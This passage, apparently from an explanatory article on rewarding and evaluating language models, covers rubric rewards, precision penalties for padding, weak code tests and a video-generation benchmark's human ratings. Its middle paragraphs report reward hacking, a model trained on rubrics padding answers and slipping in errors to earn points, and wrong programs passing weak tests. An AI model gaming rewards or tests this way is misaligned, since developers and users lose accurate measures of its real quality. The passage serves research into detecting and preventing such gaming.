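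*Eat Your Precision* (2026) also notes that the usual rubric reward doesn't penalise padding or false statements unless a rubric item covers them. It proposes dividing the answer into small units and measuring precision, the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is then a weighted harmonic mean of precision and the rubric score. With equal weights, an answer that meets every requirement but is half padding gets 2 × 1 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, instead of 1.

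Training makes such gaps more serious, because the model learns to produce whatever earns points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a model before and after training on rubrics. Strong AI judges preferred the trained version when they applied the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared overall quality without it. The paper attributes the conflict mainly to the rubric, which rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised long-windedness, factual errors and irrelevant material. The comparisons exposed a fault that the rubric had missed, but they do not prove that the trained version was worse, because AI judges have biases of their own.

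*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that as rubric training continued, quality on tasks unlike those in training first rose and then fell. Its remedy is to score answers on a changing sample of the rubric's items, which makes any particular item harder for the model to exploit but can't help with a fault that no item describes.

### Automatic checks of correctness

For programming tasks, developers can run a model's code and reward the model if the code passes tests. No judge has to interpret the standard, but the tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. MBPP, a widely used set of programming tasks, has about three tests per task. A stricter version, MBPP+, adds roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task.

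*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) explains how errors from weak tests differ from ordinary noise. A labeller who makes random mistakes might reward a wrong answer on one attempt in ten, but over many attempts correct answers would still earn more. If a wrong program passes a weak test once, it passes every time, so collecting more attempts doesn't reduce the error.

Passing the tests is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats such checks as reliable evidence that a solution is bad when it fails, but not that it is good when it passes. Where a requirement is hard to turn into a test, the paper uses a language model to search for specific errors, because finding an error is easier than confirming that there are none. This search is less reliable than running code because the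 model may also reject a valid solution.

### Different formats for different qualities

A developer can use absolute scores for some qualities and comparisons for others. *AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai et al., 2026), which evaluates models that generate video with sound, used both formats to check its automatic scores against human judgment. Ten experts judged results for 85 tasks. They scored videos one at a time on whether the written text was correct and whether the music had the right pitch. They compared videos on the consistency of faces, the clarity and coherence of speech, physical plausibility and overall match to the request.

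The division is sensible because a rater can read a shop sign or check a C major scale without seeing another video, whereas physical plausibility has no obvious unit. The table shows how well the experts agreed (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and how closely their judgments correlated with the automatic scores.

| Quality | Format | Agreement between experts | Correlation with automatic scores |
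|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | Scores | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Pitch | Scores | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Faces | Comparisons | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Speech | Comparisons | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Physical plausibility | Comparisons | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Overall match | Comparisons | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Every model scored below 12 out of 100 on pitch, so the experts gave nearly all the videos low scores. That left little variation to agree about, so the low agreement figures for pitch don't show that scoring was the wrong choice. Comparisons might have looked more consistent, but they would have shown which model was best without showing that every model had failed.

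One version of Google's Veo 3.1 received an automatic speech score of 96 out of 100. The experts' comparisons, by contrast, support ranking Veo's speech above that of weaker models, but they can't confirm that 96 is the right score. Zhou and colleagues also used only one format for each quality, so their results can't show whether the other format would have worked better.
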